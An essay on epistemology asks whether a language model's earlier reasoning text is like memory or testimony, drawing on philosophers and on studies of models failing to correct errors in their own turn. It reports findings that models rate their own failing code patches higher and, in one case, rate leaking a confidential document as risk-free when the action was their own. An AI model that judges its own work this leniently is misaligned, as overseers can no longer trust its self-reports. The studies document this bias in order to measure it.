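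Faulkner distinguishes memory from testimony by the gap between what people believe and what they say. He thinks that, other things being equal, it is irrational to disbelieve what you remember, but it can be rational to disbelieve what someone tells you, because people speak for many purposes besides informing. Sampling creates a similar gap within a model's run, through chance rather than a speaker's purposes. In this respect, relying on a sampled line is more like listening to someone than like remembering, even if the same reasoner wrote the line and later relied on it.

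### When the draw comes out right

Sampling can also undermine a correct answer. Suppose sampling had picked "340", so that the run ended at 408. Graham (2016), in *Testimonial Knowledge*, discusses Mary, who tells callers whether it is raining in her village. Sometimes she looks out of the window, and sometimes she consults an astrological table instead. Today she has looked and knows it is raining. But her caller doesn't learn this from her, because she would just as easily have said so if it were dry.

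Graham concludes that a hearer's true belief is knowledge only if it has a safe basis, meaning that a belief formed in the same way could not easily have been false. By this standard, the later step's belief that 17 × 20 is 340 is not knowledge, because the step could easily have read "320" and relied on that. Unlike Mary, the network favoured the right answer for this very question, but a 40% chance of writing the wrong one is still much too high for the basis to be safe.

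As Graham explains Burge's view, a hearer is still entitled to believe a generally reliable speaker who lies or slips on a single occasion. If the reasoning text is testimony, and nearly all of the model's arithmetic lines are true in normal conditions, a later step may be entitled to accept "320". The run's final answer of 388 would then be wrong but justified. If the text is memory, the step has a weaker justification, because the calculation behind "320" favoured a different number.

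### Can a later step recover the doubt?

The text doesn't record the probability, but anyone with the weights can rerun the network on the text before "320" and get the same split of 0.6 to 0.4. A later pass can't get the split as easily, because it outputs probabilities for the next token, not an earlier one. However, the cached vectors from the position just after "17 × 20 =" come from the computation that produced the split, so they may contain information about it that a later pass could use.

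A later step might use a doubt that the earlier step never wrote down. This would resemble another of Lackey's cases, described in The Brains Blog's *Memory as an epistemically generative source* (2019), in which a person perceives something while attending to something else. Senor readily agrees that people can form new, justified beliefs by recalling what they saw but didn't take in at the time. Networks may do something similar to some extent, since models sometimes disown text that someone else has inserted into their output.

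But a doubt recovered in this way need not be a memory of the run's own uncertainty, because the vectors, and so the doubt, would be the same if a stranger had typed "320". The vectors indicate that "320" was unlikely at that point, which is a reason for caution whoever wrote it.

The model could also multiply again. If it gets "340" this time, it has two conflicting results and can work out the product more slowly. This helps when the sampler caused the error, but much less when the network itself is wrong, because a network that gave a false product a probability of 0.95 will probably favour it again. The earlier "320" may also influence the second attempt, since it is now part of the input.

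### Always choosing the likeliest token

An operator can remove the random draw by always taking the token with the highest probability. The model then writes "340" every time and ends at 408. This makes the token closer to a sincere statement, because the model writes "340" only if the network ranked it first. The answer is also safer, but the probabilities are so close that a small change in the question's wording might put "320" ahead.

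The token still doesn't show whether its probability was 0.6 or 0.99. Suppose the model answers many questions on which the network is split 0.6 to 0.4 between two candidates, one of which is right, and the favoured candidate is right 60% of the time. Always choosing the favourite gives the right answer in 60% of cases. Sampling gives it in

$$0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.52,$$

or 52% of cases. Removing the draw therefore gains only eight percentage points, and the remaining errors come from the network's own computation.

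Always choosing the likeliest token also hides the model's doubt from anyone who sees only the text. If the operator asks for 17 × 24 twenty times, a model that does this will give the same answer every time. With sampling, about eight of the twenty runs would contain "320", and the operator could see that the model was unsure.

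## Trust in one's own past reasoning over a long chain

A single unlucky draw in sampling can turn 408 into 388. A long chain of reasoning gives errors like this many chances to occur, and nobody can redo every step before taking the next one. Suppose an astronomer before computers spends eight hours and forty pages working out by hand when a comet will return. The date depends on a figure on page 12. She remembers writing that page but not how she got the figure, and she has to announce the date tonight.

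Most people would say she may rely on page 12. Philosophers give different reasons for this and disagree about whether it matters that the figure is her own.

### Reasons to trust an earlier self

Epistemic conservatism is the view that already holding a belief gives a person some right to keep it, unless there is a special reason not to. Gilbert Harman defended it by pointing out that people forget much of the evidence for their beliefs. Christensen (2000), in *Diachronic Coherence vs. Epistemic Impartiality*, illustrates this with his own belief that India has more people than the United States. He can't remember how he came to believe it. If he needed to remember this to be justified, he would have to give up the belief and many others.

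McGrath defends a limited conservatism as an account of memory, but doubts that it can do much against scepticism. He notes that people often defend keeping a belief by saying they had no reason to give it up, but rarely defend giving one up by saying they had no reason to keep it. If the astronomer crossed out the figure on page 12 because she had no reason to keep it, she couldn't explain why she had left page 11 alone.

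A less flattering explanation of the habit is that beliefs have a kind of inertia, an idea McGrath associates with Harman and David Owens. Owens also distinguishes the rationality of a belief over time from the rationality of a person at a moment. By that distinction, if the astronomer was careless on page 12, her belief about the date has a bad history, but she may still be reasonable in holding it this evening.

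Other philosophers start from the trust people have in their present abilities. Linda Zagzebski argues that such trust is rational and inescapable. According to a review of her 2012 book *Epistemic Authority* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she allows that an extreme sceptic might be consistent. But she thinks being rational means doing better what we already do naturally, and the sceptic has stopped doing it. Foley, in *Intellectual Trust in Oneself and Others*, argues that reasonable trust in one's current opinions can be used to explain trust in one's past opinions and in other people's. The astronomer trusts her ability to multiply this evening, so it would be odd for her not to trust the same ability she had this morning.

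Extending this argument to other people is more controversial. *Epistemic trust in oneself and others* objects that self-trust creates no presumption in favour of trusting others, and that we have to learn from observation whom to trust and when. This objection is weaker when applied to an earlier self, whose training and habits the astronomer knows well. It is weaker still when applied to an earlier step in a run, because the same weights produced "340" and "408". Anyone who trusts the network's arithmetic at the later step needs a special reason to distrust it at the earlier one, although the network might be bad at arithmetic at both steps.

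### Does it matter that the figure is hers?

Christensen agrees that people should usually keep their beliefs, but his reason is that beliefs are our main store of what we have learned, not that they are ours. Holding a belief that contains no learning is no reason to keep it. If wishful thinking convinced him that his unborn child was a girl, that would give him no reason to go on believing it. His belief about India is different because he probably acquired it in a reliable way, since he went to school, reads newspapers and has family connections with the country.

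A conservative could answer that the principle covers only beliefs we have no reason to suspect. Christensen tests this version by imagining a machine that finds one question about fish on which he and a professional ichthyologist disagree, then replaces his belief with hers. He doesn't know which belief it will replace, so he has no reason to suspect any particular one, but he should obviously use the machine. He should not use it with someone who knows less about fish than he does. He thinks it makes no difference with someone who knows exactly as much. If so, the fact that he already holds a belief is not in itself a reason to keep it.

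The machine might leave him with conflicting beliefs, so Christensen restricts it to isolated facts, such as the number of species of trout, which a person might know only by rote. The astronomer's figure is not isolated, since 28 pages of work follow it. If she swapped it for a colleague's figure, her pages would no longer fit together. But the conflict would be among her current beliefs, and it gives no special authority to what she believed this morning.

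Christensen concludes that rational inquirers give an opinion no special status for being their own, a view he calls Epistemic Impartiality. People mostly rely on their own past conclusions because those are the ones available to them.

Suppose a machine predicts that you will later believe something you now reject, and you know nothing special about how reliable you will be. Foley seems to give your present opinion priority, on the grounds that you can only settle the conflict from your present position. Christensen replies that judging from your present position doesn't require judging in its favour. The same seems true of conflicts with the past. If the astronomer recalculates page 12 this evening and gets a different figure, she has to decide between the two, but she may decide to trust the morning's figure because she was fresher then.

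Hedden argues more generally in *Time-Slice Rationality* that, as far as rationality goes, your earlier and later time-slices (you at different moments) are related just as two different people are. On this view, what you ought to believe now depends on your past opinions only through their effects on your present state of mind. Your beliefs about what you used to think play the same role as your beliefs about what others think.

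This seems to conflict with how we judge people who keep changing their minds. Hedden describes Frank, a physicist who adopts a new interpretation of quantum mechanics several times a day without learning anything new. A roomful of physicists at a conference hold just as many interpretations between them, yet only Frank looks irrational. This might suggest that people should agree with their earlier selves in a way that they need not agree with one another. Hedden instead explains the difference by the physicists presumably having seen different evidence, whereas Frank has the same evidence all day. If a body of evidence supports just one attitude, anyone who responds to it properly will be fairly stable without a separate rule about stability. That attitude may be a range of probabilities instead of a single one, and Hedden cites Sarah Moss for another time-slice defence of such ranges.

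One of Hedden's arguments uses a teletransporter. A machine in New York scans a woman, destroys her body and creates exact copies of her in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Philosophers dispute whether she survives as one copy, both or neither. Hedden thinks we can use each copy's evidence to work out what she ought to believe, without settling that dispute. Language models are routinely copied in a similar way. An operator who wants several answers to one question can copy the text after "340" and let each copy continue separately. It would be strange if a later step could add 68 only in the copy that counts as the original run.

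Hedden also uses a case from Frank Arntzenius. A coin toss decides whether you travel to Shangri La by the mountains or by the sea. If you go by the sea, the guardians will replace your memory of the journey with a memory of the mountains when you arrive. You go by the mountains, so they leave your memory alone. On the way you are rightly certain of your route. Hedden thinks you should be only 50% confident of it once you arrive, because you would have the same memory either way. Your belief has lost its excellent support even though your memory is intact. A preservativist can answer that your knowledge of the guardians' plan is a defeater. But you had that knowledge all along, and it didn't undermine your belief while you could see the mountains.

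Suppose the astronomer wanted the comet to return in her lifetime so badly that she forgot every result that suggested otherwise. Hedden holds that her remaining belief may be rational if the bias is gone and she has no sign that it ever existed, though he grants that she is worse off than someone who kept the evidence. This consequence of his view will seem too lenient to anyone who thinks the history of a belief affects its justification.

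If Hedden is right, it matters much less whether "340" reaches the later step as memory or as testimony. The step should trust the line as much as the evidence available at that step supports, and the line's origin matters only as part of that evidence. Hedden leaves some room for Burge's view by allowing that actually remembering something may be a different mental state from seeming to remember it. It is hard to see how this exception could apply to a forward pass, because the computation on a given text is the same whoever wrote it. A network already works roughly as Hedden thinks people should, since the past affects it only through what is available to it now.

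Easwaran and Stern, in *Diachronic and Interpersonal Coherence*, agree with Christensen that there is no general rational pressure for people's opinions to fit together over time, but argue that such pressure exists in particular cases. *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) proposes one rule that does extend over time, which is to fill in the details of one's partial plans. A model that sets out to multiply 17 by 20 and by 4 and then add the results has something like a partial plan. That plan would give it a reason to add the two products once it has them, but no evidence that either is correct.

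### A thousand steps

A default right to trust one's past reasoning leaves open how much trust a long calculation deserves. Suppose the astronomer's forty pages contain 1,000 steps, she gets each step right 99.9% of the time, and her errors are independent of one another. The chance that all the steps are right is

$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37.$$

She has therefore probably made a mistake somewhere, although she can be very confident about any single line. The chance that every step is correct falls below one half at the 693rd step. Her date might still be correct, because errors can be too small to matter or can cancel each other out, but she can hardly count on that.

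It matters whether the errors are independent. Suppose instead that she makes mistakes only on the one day in ten when she has a fever, and that she gets 1% of her steps wrong on those days. Her average error rate is still 0.1%, but about 90% of her long calculations will contain no errors.

*In Defence of Single-Premise Closure* illustrates how risk builds up when someone combines many premises. Twenty independent claims, each with a 5% chance of being false, have only about a 36% chance of all being true. Many philosophers accept that a person can therefore be justified in believing each of many claims but not their conjunction. But they have usually thought that deduction from a single premise is safe, because a conclusion can't be less probable than a premise that entails it.

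In *Rational Self-Doubt and the Failure of Closure*, Schechter argues that a long chain of simple, correct deductions can fail to preserve justification. Suppose someone starts from a justified belief, draws a simple conclusion from it, then another from that, and continues for a very long time without making a mistake. She knows that she, like anyone, sometimes makes mistakes, so by the end she should think it likely that she has made one somewhere. It would then be irresponsible for her to believe the final conclusion. Since she was justified at the start and isn't at the end, at least one simple, correct step must have failed to pass on her justification. Schechter's explanation is that she should lose a tiny amount of confidence at every step.

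One could object that she may be justified in believing the conclusion but not in believing that she is justified. Timothy Williamson takes a similar view about knowledge. Schechter replies with an example from Adam Elga, in which a pilot works out which way to turn and then learns that the plane is high enough to cause hypoxia, a lack of oxygen that impairs reasoning without the sufferer noticing. The pilot's brain is in fact fine and the answer is right, but it would still be irresponsible to turn the plane without checking. Saying that the pilot has an excuse for checking doesn't explain what would be wrong with *not* checking.

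Schechter also considers an argument adapted from David Lewis, who imagined *Consumer Reports* rating consumer magazines and ranking a competitor above itself. It would then be recommending a toaster to its readers while advising them to trust another magazine more. Perhaps a reasoner who doubts her own basic rules is incoherent in the same way. Schechter finds it hard to say where the argument goes wrong, but it doesn't justify trusting a long deduction, because the astronomer can have complete faith in the rules of arithmetic and still suspect that she misapplied one on page 12.

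*In Defence of Single-Premise Closure* responds with the case of Beth, an excellent logician. While she is asleep, a scientist puts a chip in her brain that has a 90% chance of spoiling any deduction she attempts. The next morning the chip happens not to work, and she correctly deduces something from a premise she knows. She seems to know the conclusion, although she was very likely to go wrong. She was lucky to reason correctly, but this kind of luck doesn't prevent knowledge, just as an employee who accidentally overhears that he is about to lose his job still knows it. Given that she did reason correctly, her conclusion is at least as likely to be true as her premise.

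However, Beth has never heard of the chip, whereas Schechter's reasoner knows that she makes mistakes. The example therefore gives good reason to think that someone can still know something despite a risk of error she is unaware of, but much less reason to think that someone who knows about the risk may ignore it.

For a language model, the memory answer differs less from the testimony answer as the chain gets longer. Burge can say that the astronomer's proof contains no premise about her reliability, and that her doubts are defeaters. But after 1,000 steps, she has to consider how often she makes mistakes to know how strong those doubts should be, and a hearer would ask the same about a speaker. Similarly, if a run's final answer depends on 1,000 earlier lines, the support for that answer depends on how often such lines are right, even if the run remembers them all.

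### Checking with the same network

Mathematicians deal with the risk by checking. Schechter points out that they test a proof's result against examples and against what experts would expect, which helps to explain why we trust long proofs. The astronomer can check her pages too. If she finds and repairs 90% of her errors, the chance of an error remaining at any one step falls from 0.001 to 0.0001, and the chance that the whole calculation is right rises to

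$$0.9999^{1000} \approx 0.90.$$

This assumes that her checking does no harm. Suppose that, besides repairing 90% of the errors, she wrongly "corrects" one good line in every thousand. Then about 0.11% of her lines will be wrong after the check, up from 0.1% before it, and the chance of a perfect calculation falls to about 0.33. Schechter notes that too much checking can introduce more errors than it removes.

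Checking also has to stop somewhere, since the astronomer could misapply her methods of checking as easily as her methods of calculation. Schechter answers that people should check as much as is reasonable given their mental resources, so someone with more resources has a greater responsibility to check. This seems sensible, but it gives little guidance on how much checking is reasonable in a particular case.

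The improvement from 0.37 to 0.90 also depends on the check catching errors that the original work missed. Hedden's rule is to defer to other people, or to your past self, if you think they have strictly more evidence than you and reason well from it. The astronomer can defer to her morning self under this rule, because that morning she had in mind the working for page 12, which she has since forgotten. An earlier forward pass doesn't qualify, because it had less text than the later one. Its advantage is that it used its computation to multiply 17 by 20, while the later pass uses its computation for other things.

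The step that writes a calculation and the later step that checks it are nearly the same reasoner because they use the same weights. If those weights make the model treat a false product as true, it will probably repeat the mistake when it checks. The original line is also in the text by then and may influence the result. An error that came from random sampling is less likely to recur.

Hedden gives a reason to discount agreement of this kind. A second statement adds less support when it has the same source as the first. If Alice tells you something and Bob then tells you the same thing, his word adds less once you learn that he got it from her. The same is true if Alice tells you twice.

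The size of the effect is easy to calculate. Take a yes-or-no question on which neither answer is more likely at the outset, and two sources that are each right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent and they agree, the probability that they are right is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.9}{0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1} \approx 0.988.$$

But if the second source always repeats the first one's answer, their agreement leaves the probability at 0.9, and a hundred more repetitions wouldn't change it. If the second source repeats the first answer only half the time, whether that answer is right or wrong, and is otherwise independent, agreement raises the probability to about 0.94.

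A check that repeats the first answer half the time also finds fewer errors. It contradicts only 45% of wrong answers, compared with 90% for an independent check of this kind. If the astronomer's checks found and repaired 45% of her errors instead of 90%, her chance of a perfect calculation would be about 0.58 instead of 0.90.

The same network produces both the earlier and later steps, which makes it reasonable to trust them equally but also makes the later step a poor check on the earlier one. An astronomer who rechecks her morning's arithmetic in the evening has this problem to some extent, since if she has always believed that 7 × 8 is 54, she will repeat the mistake. But she can return to it after a night's sleep or ask a colleague who learned arithmetic from someone else. A model can reduce the overlap by using another method. If it first calculated 17 × 24 as 340 + 68 = 408, it could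 check the answer by calculating 17 × 25 = 425 and subtracting 17. This won't help if it has misread the question, since it will probably misread it the same way again.

### When a later step has to defer

A model can recheck any one line of a long calculation, but it can't recheck every line in a single forward pass. Each pass sends the text through a fixed number of layers (80 in Llama 3 70B), and each layer works on the output of the layers below it. A pass can run many operations in parallel, but only a limited number that each need the result of the one before. Suppose a calculation has 1,000 steps that depend on each other in this way, with no shortcut. Even if each step took only one layer, an 80-layer network couldn't redo the calculation in one pass. The cached vectors don't remove this limit, because the network computed them from the text through the same 80 layers.

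The later step can get past the limit by accepting numbers already in the text. If it accepts the result of step 999, only one step remains.

The run as a whole can recheck the chain by writing it out again, which would take about as much text as the first attempt. Each new line would depend on the lines before it, and the last step would again rely on 999 results that the run couldn't recompute in one pass.

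Schechter's view about limited resources suggests that relying on unchecked lines can be reasonable here. It applies most naturally to a single pass, which cannot do more. It is a weaker excuse for the run, which could use more tokens for checking, and for the operator, who sets the token limit. A lack of time to check also doesn't make a line more likely to be true. If the operator can run only one check on a long calculation, a calculator will usually be a better choice than a second attempt by the same network, because the calculator is unlikely to repeat the network's mistakes.

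## The same error in the model's own text and in a user's message

A model might let the false line "17 × 20 = 350" stand in its own reasoning text, even though it would object at once if a user wrote it. Several researchers have looked for this difference by putting the same words in both places. In effect, they apply Clark's test for Otto's notebook, which measures how far a system guards against error in a given channel.

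### One error in two places

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, gave 14 open models questions, each with a wrong answer or a faulty solution. In one condition, the error was in the model's own turn, and the model continued writing from there. In the other, the same error was in the user's message, and the model wrote a reply. Tsui counted how often the model ended with the correct answer. The models ranged from small versions of Llama and Qwen to DeepSeek-V3. None was a reasoning model (one trained to write long reasoning before it answers).

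There are three sets of questions. The first has 286 trivial ones, such as 1 + 1 with the answer 3. The second has 1,313 school word problems with mistakes that GPT-4.1 inserted. The third has 448 mathematical solutions in which language models made real errors. The table gives the average share of correct final answers.

| Questions | Error in the user's message | Error in the model's own turn | Own turn, followed by "Wait" |
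|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| School word problems | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Solutions with real errors | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

Tsui calls the gap between the first two columns the self-correction blind spot. If $A_{\text{own}}$ and $A_{\text{user}}$ are a model's accuracy in the two conditions, the blind spot is

$$1 - \frac{A_{\text{own}}}{A_{\text{user}}}.$$

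Claude Sonnet 4 solved 97.4% of the word problems when the error was in the user's message and 65.5% when it was in its own turn, so its blind spot on that set was about 33%. Its average blind spot over the three sets was 41.4%, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's was 52.5%. The average for the 14 open models was 64.5%. Outsiders can't write in the model's turn with most other closed models, so Tsui couldn't test them this way.

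Because the blind spot is a ratio, it can be large even when the difference in accuracy is small. Llama-3.1-8B has a blind spot of 89% on the third set, where it corrected 18% of the errors in users' messages and 2% of those in its own turn. Still, missing knowledge can't explain the gap, since a model that corrects an error in a user's message has the knowledge to correct the same error in its own text.

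One weakness of the comparison is that, on the trivial questions, the text inserted in the model's own turn is already a complete answer, so the model can stop there, as it does in Tsui's printed example. A user's message, by contrast, calls for a reply, and the error is the obvious thing to reply about. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate whose turn the text is in from where it comes in the conversation, and so makes claims about conversational role, not authorship.

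### Why the error survives

When Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error in the model's own turn, the blind spot fell by 89.3% on average, which would take it from 64.5% to about 7%. The model can therefore reject an error that is in its own turn. Part of the gain on the trivial questions was easy to get, because 142 of the 286 ask which of two numbers is larger or smaller, and a model that merely changes its answer gets those right. That can't explain the rise from 18.3% to 79.6% on the word problems.

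Tsui's explanation is that ordinary training data contain few self-corrections. In the standard instruction datasets that Tsui examined, the median example had no words like "Wait" or "However". This makes sense, because people who write example answers usually delete their mistakes instead of leaving them in and correcting them later. In two datasets that reasoning models generated, the medians were 30 and 170 such words.

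To test the explanation, Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B further on 5,306 examples that included corrections, and the model's blind spot fell by 76%. More than 98% of the examples were unrelated to mathematics, so the model probably learned a habit of correcting itself rather than more arithmetic. On the word problems, its accuracy with errors in its own turn rose from 1.9% to 36.3%. Its accuracy with users' errors fell from 65.2% to 55.6%, which also made the blind spot look a little smaller.

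The training data could explain how models came to treat their own text as settled. But the data are also consistent with the weaker claim that models just never learned to *write* that an earlier line was wrong. In that case, they may not be relying on the line at all.

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for the weaker reading in *The Self-Correction Illusion*. They put a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, among the model's own thoughts and asked it to check its reasoning. In other conditions, they added a copy of the claim in a user's message, a calculator's output or a block labelled "memory". Llama-3.3-70B never explicitly rejected the claim when it was only in its own thoughts. It did so in 60% of cases when the copy was in a user's message and in 87% when it was in the memory block. Adding a second copy to the model's own thoughts barely raised the rejection rate.

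But the final answers changed much less, because the models often worked out the right number without mentioning the wrong one. Chen and colleagues conclude that models can check such a claim but lack "addressability", the ability to single it out as something to name and reject.

Another test in the same paper fits the weaker reading less well, because the model did rely on its own text. On problems that Qwen2.5-72B could already solve, it adopted a false claim in about 83% of cases when the claim appeared in its own thoughts, but in at most 3.3% when the same claim came from outside. The two tests used differently selected problems, and only 30 per setting, so it is hard to say how often a model that doesn't mention an error is also relying on it.

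Oddly, the block labelled "memory" drew the most objections in most of the mathematical tests. Labelling a text as memory evidently doesn't make the model use it in later steps as it would use its own text. Adding one sentence that told the model to treat the block as true and not to verify it raised adoption of the false claim from 3.3% to 70%.

Tsui also found that, in two small models, the internal vectors at the end of the error differ on average depending on whether the error is in the model's own text or in a user's message. Shifting Llama-3.1-8B's vectors along this average difference, towards their state when a user had made the error, raised accuracy on the word problems from 1.9% to 31.4%. A random shift of the same size raised it only to 2.8%. So the network represents whose turn the text is in, and this affects whether it corrects the text. "Wait" hardly moves the vectors in this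 direction, so it must work in some other way.

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) proposes that stronger models make "deeper" errors, which are harder to correct. This might explain why a model fails to fix the mistakes it makes naturally, but it can't explain Tsui's gap, because the error there is equally deep in both conditions.

### A mathematical theory that does not fit the experiment

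Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, offer a more ambitious explanation. They represent an error as a small disturbance to the network's internal state and use a number $\rho$ to describe whether such disturbances grow or die out over many steps. They claim to prove that a model has a blind spot exactly when $\rho \geq 1$, and that a word like "Wait" overcomes it when the word's effect $\kappa$ on the internal state exceeds

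$$\kappa^{*} = \frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}.$$

The proof treats the model's own error as a disturbance in its internal state and the user's error as text. In Tsui's experiment, both errors are text that the experimenter inserted, so the experiment doesn't contain the difference that the theory explains.

The formula for "Wait" also has a problem. Petrova and Vejsiu estimate $\rho$ at 1.31 for a Llama model, which makes $\kappa^{*}$ about −0.13. Since $\kappa$ can't be negative, any word should remove the blind spot. They call the threshold vacuous when $\rho \geq 1$, but those are the only cases in which their theory predicts a blind spot. To recover Tsui's result, they use $\rho = 0.95$, a value at which their own theorem predicts no blind spot. The theory gives no reason to prefer it to the explanation based on training data.

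### Reasoning models

If a shortage of self-corrections in training causes the blind spot, reasoning models should have less of it, and they do. Tsui found that their blind spots were small and sometimes negative. Qwen3-32B can run with its reasoning mode on or off, which allows a comparison using the same weights. Averaged over the three sets, it overcame 4.5% of the errors in its own turn with reasoning off, 79.3% with reasoning off and "Wait" added, and 89.4% with reasoning on.

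Work from 2026 mostly agrees. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) took problems that nine open reasoning models had all solved, altered the reasoning partway through, sometimes with wrong steps or invented mathematical facts, and let each model continue. Most of the models still reached the right answer nearly every time, though the smallest did worse. Expressions of doubt became more common just after a change and returned to normal within about five sentences. Adding "Wait" usually helped only a little, presumably because these models often write it unprompted. In one example, a model wrote "Wait" after a correct inserted step, checked the step and kept it, so this kind of doubt doesn't automatically lead a model to reject a step.

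Chen and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 rejected the false claim every time, wherever it appeared. For the two other reasoning models they tested, moving the claim to a user's message made no significant difference.

Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, inserted arithmetic mistakes into the reasoning of three DeepSeek-R1 models. On school word problems, the models gave the right final answer in 55% to 78% of cases even though the reasoning had ended with a wrong one. When no mistakes were inserted, the smallest model's own reasoning went wrong on 17.5% of the problems, and it still gave the right final answer on only 1.9%, so it recovered from about one in nine of its own failures.

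Tsui found a similar result for natural errors in ordinary models. When Tsui showed models their own uncorrected errors in a user's message, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Moving the text to another turn doesn't help much when the model can't recognize what is wrong with it. Inserted errors are easier to notice because the model probably wouldn't have made them itself. The 64.5% therefore measures how differently models treat errors in their own text and in a user's message, but it is weak evidence of how many of their everyday mistakes they could catch.

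How well reasoning models recover also depends on the task. According to *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026), they recover from failures two to three times as often as ordinary models on tasks that reward step-by-step computation, but less often than ordinary models do on a logic test that rewards pattern-matching. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) reports that four ordinary open models rarely detect their errors as they write, although inserting expressions of uncertainty steers them away from wrong paths. Even when told where the error was, they solved fewer than 40% of the problems. All these tests used models well behind the leading ones of late 2026, which may behave differently.

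### Rating one's own work

Tsui's questions all contain an error, so a model that distrusted everything users wrote would score well. Testing whether a model judges one source more accurately than the other also requires correct work. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) used both correct and flawed work in *Self-Attribution Bias*. They tested ten models, by their own count, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on tasks such as repairing software and handling email. The models rated an action either in a new conversation, where it was in the user's turn, or after it had appeared in their own turn.

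One task was to rate the correctness of software patches, and the researchers could compare the ratings with the results of automatic tests. They used a statistic called AUROC to measure how well the ratings separated patches that passed from patches that failed. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen passing patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

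The AUROC of the model's ratings was 0.99 when its patch was in a user's turn, 0.89 when it rated the patch in the same turn in which it wrote it, and 0.92 when it rated a patch from its previous turn. The ratings therefore put a bad patch above a good one in about 1%, 11% and 8% of pairs, respectively. The model gave higher ratings when the patch was in its own turn, mainly to patches that failed.

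In some extreme cases, Claude Opus 4 rated the risk of leaking a confidential document at 9 or 10 out of 10 when it saw the action in a new conversation, and at 0 when the action was its own. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason didn't consistently reduce the bias.

Telling a model who had written a patch made little difference. Ratings of the same patch usually stayed within half a point out of ten, whether the prompt attributed it to the model, to another model or to nobody. The text's position in the conversation mattered much more, especially when the model had actually written it. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches as if they were its own earlier output, the AUROC stayed at 0.99.

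A network computes the same thing from the same text whoever wrote it, so who actually wrote a text can matter only through differences in the text itself. A model's own patch may be more predictable to it than another model's patch, for instance. A knowledge gap that affects both writing and rating a patch doesn't explain the result here, because the same model rated the same patches accurately when they were in a user's turn.

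These results suggest having a model review its work in a new session. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested this with Claude Opus 4.6 on 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts containing 150 planted errors. Song scored the reviews with F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of complaints that are right. A review in a new session scored 28.6%, compared with 21.7% for a second review in the original session. But a single review in the original session scored 27.1%, which was not statistically significantly different from the new session's score.

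Song's first version also reported a clear advantage over the single review. The corrected version drops one run because most of its recorded findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files. The reviews also differed in language, with Korean in the original session and English in the new one. So there is some evidence that a second review works better in a new session than in the original one, but not that a review in a new session works better than a single review. A new session also removes the instructions and the working, so it changes much more than whose text the model seems to be reading.

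### Treating a line as settled and being right to

In ordinary models, later steps tend to build on the model's own text but assess the same words when a user writes them. This resembles Faulkner's contrast between memory, which it is normally irrational to disbelieve, and testimony, which one can reasonably doubt. By Clark's test, the model's own text works more like memory, and the user's message more like something the model perceives.

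One exception to this pattern is a finding by Pan and colleagues, cited by Chen and colleagues, that most instruction-tuned models favour a user's claim about something over the claim in their own turn. Perhaps models are critical of users mainly on matters they can check, like arithmetic. Qwen3-32B is also an actual example of the problem with using Clark's test to draw a reasoner's boundary, since by that test, switching on its reasoning mode would move its own text towards the outside of its mind.

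How models treat a line doesn't tell us how they *should* treat it. One could defend some difference without giving the model's own text any special status, by appealing to how often each source is right. Suppose 0.1% of a model's own arithmetic lines are false, but 20% of the lines that users paste in are, since people often ask for help when something has gone wrong. Suppose also that a quick check tells true lines from false ones 90% of the time. If the check goes against a user's line, the chance that the line is false is

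$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.1} \approx 0.69.$$

For one of the model's own lines, the same calculation gives less than 0.01. It would then be reasonable to reject the user's line and keep the model's, even though the check gave the same result for both. Someone who agrees with Christensen that an opinion deserves no extra weight for being one's own could accept this.

But the defence fails for many of the errors in these experiments. A check on 1 + 1 = 3 is hardly ever wrong. If it errs once in a million, a line that fails it is almost certainly false, even if only 0.1% of the lines from that source are false. Yet models failed to overcome about half of the errors in their own turn on the trivial questions.

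The defence also doesn't explain the software ratings. A model with good reason to think its own patches better than most could raise all its ratings, but this would leave the patches in the same order and the AUROC at 0.99. (Ratings stop at 10, so raising them might create some ties at the top.) The fall to 0.89 means that the model made worse use of the information it could see than it did in the other setting.

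The memory answer doesn't justify the treatment either. In Tsui's experiment, the run never concluded that 1 + 1 is 3, so it had no such conclusion to preserve. The run did produce the model's own bad patches, but preservative memory adds no support, so the patches are no better supported when the model rates them than when it wrote them. An epistemic conservative would let the model keep an earlier conclusion only until it had a special reason to doubt it, and a flaw that the model can see is such a reason.

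The testimony answer also implies that a hearer who can see that a statement is false should reject it. The two answers therefore agree about these errors, so the experiments can't show which is right. A later step can't check some lines, such as a long product with its working deleted. On the memory answer, the model might be right to treat such a line in its own text as settled, if the run really did the multiplication.

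## Reasoning text that the model did not write

In 1970, the American philosopher Sydney Shoemaker introduced the idea of quasi-memory, which Burge argued against. Someone quasi-remembers an event if they seem to remember it and this apparent memory was caused, in the way memories normally are, by somebody's experience of the event, perhaps another person's. Ordinary memories are the quasi-memories that come from one's own past. In a later example by Derek Parfit, surgeons copy some of Paul's memory traces into Jane's brain, and she seems to remember walking around Venice, where she has never been.

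If Jane knows about the operation, she shouldn't conclude that she has been to Venice, but she can still learn something about the city because somebody saw it. The thought "I worked this out earlier" similarly implies two things, that somebody worked it out and that I was the one who did. The first can be true even if the second is false. If the surgeons had copied Paul's memory of multiplying 17 by 20, Jane would be wrong about who did the calculation, but it would still have happened and would still support the answer, 340.

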